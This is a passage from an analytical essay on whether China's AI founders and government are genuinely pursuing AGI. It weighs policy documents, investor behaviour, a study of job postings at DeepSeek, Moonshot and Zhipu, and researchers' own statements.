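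The plan also lists frontier science projects. The entry on AI covers chips, basic software, model design and algorithms. A separate entry on brain science includes a general intelligence system modelled on the brain. Such a system is closer to what Zeng Yi wants than to anything Liang or Yang is building.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Some observers think the plan confirmed an ambition Beijing had held for years. Jamestown Foundation had already argued in 2025 that AGI was a top priority of the Chinese state. Its best argument is that the leadership treats frontier research and wide use of AI as supporting each other, so a policy focused on applications doesn't show indifference to AGI. A 2026 essay in The Wire China makes a similar point. It attributes foreign observers' surprise at Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 to analysts who had taken Beijing's focus on economic growth as proof that China was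 "not AGI-pilled", meaning not convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously.

The Jamestown Foundation's evidence is weaker than this argument. The foundation finds AGI ambitions in a 2018 speech by Xi, while conceding that he didn't use the term. It also cites a June 2025 ministry meeting where officials discussed general-purpose large models, but if Qian is right that Beijing now separates such models from AGI, that meeting is not evidence about AGI. Its evidence about institutions is stronger. The Beijing government and two national ministries backed Song-Chun Zhu's institute in 2020, and in April 2025 Shanghai launched a programme for general AI that included embodied and brain-inspired research.

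Researchers at CSET take a position between the two sides. Responding to op-eds by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, which praised China for applying AI widely while American companies concentrated on AGI, they agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but say it has "by no means de-emphasized" AGI. Two CSET analysts, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, discuss "China's quest" for AGI as a national goal in an interview with Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*. But Hannas and Chang had concluded in 2022 that the Chinese term for AGI covers AI below human ability, so the goal they describe may be less demanding than what Americans mean by AGI.

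Chan looks at what Beijing does. A government sprinting to AGI, he argues, would have three reasons to behave differently:

- It would import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could. Beijing has limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers.
- It would take over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and combine them. Chan found no sign of this.
- It would want the best models kept secret. Beijing promotes open ones.

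These tests are better at showing whether a government is racing to build AGI than whether it wants AGI at all. A government that wanted AGI but expected it to take twenty years would also protect its chipmakers. So might one that believed it could catch up after someone else built AGI first, since it would see no need to hurry. Chan finds this belief common in China. He quotes Yang Qiang, the computer scientist whose advice on persistence Tang remembered, comparing AI to the internet, which began in the United States before Chinese companies caught up.

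ChinaTalk concludes that the Skeptic wins its debate, at least on government policy. It set a high standard, asking whether policymakers believed that AI would probably surpass people in essentially every field within years rather than decades. Liang would only partly meet this standard, since his longest estimate in 2024 was ten years. ChinaTalk also criticises its own question, because "China" includes founders who dream of AGI, officials who want practical results and investors who waver between the two.

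In a long speech on AI in Shanghai in July 2026, days after Kimi K3 came out, Xi praised open-source models and said that AI must always remain under human control. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* interprets the speech and earlier policy documents as treating AI as a normal technology that should spread as widely as the internet. Arcesati disputes this comparison in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, writing that for Beijing AI is "unlike any other general-purpose technology". This view is compatible with doubts about a race, because Beijing can consider AI exceptionally important without expecting it to become smarter than people.

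Most of the disagreement about government policy comes from conflating pursuing AGI with racing to reach it. The Chinese state has paid for research on general AI since at least 2020 and now names it in its main plan, but there is little evidence that its leaders expect AGI soon or have organised the economy to reach it first.

### What the order of events implies

The founders probably didn't get their aim of building AGI from official statements. The 2017 plan came early enough to influence them, but it contained only one technical line about general AI, and the founders don't mention it when they explain where their interest came from. Tang's 2021 forecasts and Yang's fundraising for Moonshot came before the Politburo's readout. High-Flyer announced its AGI venture the same spring as the readout, so the government's new interest could have encouraged it, but the company had bought its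 chips two years earlier.

Tang relied on public money for Wu Dao. The project helped him pursue his aim but was not its source, since he had begun trying to imitate human thought earlier.

Influence may also have run the other way. Qian describes AGI in China as a bottom-up movement that gradually reached Beijing, which she calls "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She traces phrases in the 2026 plan to scientists who had used them earlier:

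- Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, spoke in 2024 of fusing general and specialised models.
- Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua described in 2025 how swarms of agents produce collective intelligence.
- Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. He thinks AGI has to perceive and act in the physical and social world.

The matching phrases are weaker evidence than the briefing, because by 2025 nearly everyone in AI was talking about agents and robots, and swarm intelligence was already a research topic in the 2017 plan. Four months after Zheng's briefing, the government still left AGI out of the AI+ initiative.

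None of these scientists founded DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu, and their emphasis on bodies and swarms differs from Liang's. If the founders influenced the plan, they probably did so through their success. Liang met the premier, Li Qiang, and then Xi within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025. But his meeting with Li was supposedly about the annual government work report, and ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes that the report later promised wider use of large models, along with AI phones and computers. If Liang had argued for AGI, the report showed little sign of it.

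### Would talk of AGI please officials?

A founder who wanted only to please officials would have done better to talk about something other than AGI. According to Qian, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, says that bringing practical AI to everyone matters more to China than the "grand narrative" of AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has said much the same. Qian also finds that state-backed laboratories present their AGI research as part of the AI+ initiative, which they would not need to do if mentioning AGI were the best way to get funding.

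The term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. This ambiguity offered founders some protection, since an official could always read it as general-purpose AI. Liang and Yang gave up that protection when they used the English abbreviation "AGI".

Prominence also carries risks for founders. ChinaTalk's Skeptic recalls that Premier Li Keqiang courted Jack Ma in 2013 and praised Alibaba for creating jobs, years before regulators cracked down on the company. A founder with a grand vision may attract similar government attention.

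Zhipu had more reason than DeepSeek or Moonshot to keep officials happy, because it sold to government bodies and state-owned companies. Zhang Peng was a co-chair when the Bank of China launched a trillion-yuan programme for AI in January 2025. The programme was worth about $28 billion a year, but it also covered robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and low-flying aircraft, so Zhipu could have asked for a share without mentioning AGI.

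### Investors before and after DeepSeek

Investors had less money to offer than the state at first, and many disliked the idea of AGI. Allen Zhu Xiaohu called believers in AGI delusional and saw "no point" in dealing with China's generative AI start-ups. He wasn't a neutral judge, because his firm had backed the company Yang left to found Moonshot. But Liang also complained that investors wanted quick returns.

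Investors were cautious about Chinese AI start-ups. According to ChinaTalk's figures from early 2025, no major Chinese AI start-up with outside investors was worth more than $3.3 billion, while OpenAI was valued at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion. Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI, while Alibaba, Moonshot's largest backer, had put about $1 billion into Moonshot.

By the summer of 2026, investors valued Moonshot alone at more than ten times that $3.3 billion ceiling, and they valued DeepSeek even higher after its first funding round. DeepSeek's success had already softened Zhu's view by February 2025, though no new argument about general intelligence had appeared. The company had shown that a Chinese firm's research could bring it worldwide fame, which could in turn bring customers.

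Even so, AGI talk had some use with investors before DeepSeek's success. Yang raised over $1 billion in early 2024, around the time Zhu was mocking believers. The talk seems to have put off investors like Zhu and attracted those willing to wait. Yang's remark that a company's story depends on what investors think shows that he knew this, but he had committed himself to pursuing AGI a year earlier, when he left a company that already had backers.

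In a talk reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Song-Chun Zhu says most company people who talk about AGI are "just entrepreneurs" who use it to raise money and get attention and haven't researched it deeply. This may be true of some companies, but Tang and Yang had published research on language models well before ChatGPT. Song-Chun Zhu also runs a state-backed institute with general AI in its name, so he competes with the companies over what the term means and who should get funding for it.

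By 2025 the term "AGI" had become a joke as well as a selling point. Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that advertised itself as "all about bubbles". Zhipu, ByteDance and the venture capital firm ZhenFund were among those that sent flowers for its opening.

### When a mission costs something and when it pays

A company sacrifices something for its mission when it refuses money for the mission's sake, as Liang did when he turned investors away in March 2025. Tang sacrificed little by comparison with his promise of July 2026, because it also served Zhipu's main business.

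An AGI mission can lose a company investment, but it can also reduce what the company has to pay its staff. Good AI researchers can choose between employers, and some will accept less money or more risk to work on a problem they care about. Yang benefited from this in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT had made researchers eager to work on AGI. Liang's agreement with Jack Welch about the importance of vision suggests that he also saw a shared aim as a way to run a company.

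An AGI mission helps a company recruit only if recruits believe it, and researchers soon notice if managers keep moving them to products. So even a founder who cared only about profit would have a reason to make some visible sacrifices for AGI. Giving up revenue is still evidence that a founder is sincere, but it is weaker evidence when the sacrifice also helps to keep scarce staff.

A founder's vision isn't enough to keep staff, either, which is partly why Liang wanted DeepSeek's employees to have valuable share options in 2026. By then they were famous, and rivals could offer them far more than in 2023.

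Openness, like AGI, is an ideal that attracts researchers. Lily Ottinger, a ChinaTalk writer who toured Chinese laboratories, says in *Kimi and Xi* that researchers there feel strongly about it. They had learned from open-source software and wanted to give something back, and some told her it was "in our blood". A researcher could join DeepSeek for that reason without an opinion about AGI.

### What the companies hire for

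Job advertisements can be used to check a company's stated mission against its plans, because they have to describe the work it wants done. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, sorts advertisements from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance and Alibaba by subject, location and required experience. Most of the figures come from the companies' careers sites on 23 June 2026. The table gives the results for the three companies whose founders say their companies exist to build AGI.

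| Area of work | DeepSeek | Moonshot | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and coding agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Role-play and AI companions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robotics | No | No | Yes |
| AI for science | No | No | Yes |
| Image and video generation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Voice | No | Yes | Yes |

DeepSeek's job advertisements fit what Liang had told investors a month earlier. The company was hiring for coding agents but not for robots or video generation, which he had placed late on his roadmap or left off it. Only one of its 47 advertisements was for a sales job. DeepSeek also advertised for work on role-play, which is harder to explain because nothing in Liang's "main line" of AGI obviously requires it.

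Moonshot's hiring also centred on language models. Its jobs in finding and serving customers were mostly in marketing, while Zhipu's were mostly in sales to businesses. Some of Zhipu's advertisements named government institutions and state-owned companies as target clients. Two weeks before Tang wrote his letter about three peaks, Zhipu was advertising jobs in every area in the table, so its hiring looked much less concentrated than DeepSeek's. However, its two robotics jobs belonged to X-Lab, a unit for exploratory research.

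The companies were also looking for young people. Chinese laboratories asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at American ones. The gap is partly due to counting advertisements with no stated requirement as zero. Without them, the Chinese average rises to 3.4 years. Young researchers may be easier to recruit with a mission because they have had less time to build a career elsewhere. But the government also presses universities to find jobs for graduates, and ByteDance, which does not present itself mainly as an AGI company, also has a programme for students and recent graduates.

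Wu and colleagues mention AGI in connection with only one of their 1,604 job advertisements, for a robotics job at Alibaba, where "passion" for AGI counted in an applicant's favour. They weren't testing whether companies want AGI, and the other advertisements may also have used the term. The Alibaba advertisement suggests that the company, which took up AGI late and alongside a large cloud business, also thought the term might help it find the right people.

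Job advertisements are an incomplete record of a company's work. They show vacancies on one day, not how many people already work on a subject or how much computing power they get, and companies may recruit their most important researchers privately. The study found no advertised coding jobs at MiniMax, although the company was investing heavily in coding agents. The lack of advertised robotics jobs at DeepSeek is therefore only modest evidence that the company was ignoring robots.

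### What researchers say in person

Western visitors asked researchers at Chinese AI laboratories what they were working towards, and each gave almost the same answer: "I want AI to replace myself." None described AGI in the grand terms their companies' founders had used in public. The visitors suspected that the answer was a safe one to give foreigners who might write it down, because it made AI sound useful in a way that suited the state.

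The answer isn't entirely safe, because the government worries about AI's effect on employment, a subject that comes up repeatedly in the Five-Year Plan. But a researcher who talks about automating only his own job isn't threatening other people's jobs.

It is also more ambitious than it sounds, because an AI that could replace an AI researcher could help build its own successor, which is the fourth step on Liang's roadmap. The researchers may have been describing the founders' aim in terms of their own work, or just hoping for better tools.

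Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* warns that the people its writer met were doing their best to make a good impression. Some researchers may have repeated an agreed answer, and others may have had no wider vision to hide, but visits like these can't settle which. The founders' interviews show what they wanted the public to believe about their companies, but it is much less certain how many of their employees share the aim of building AGI.
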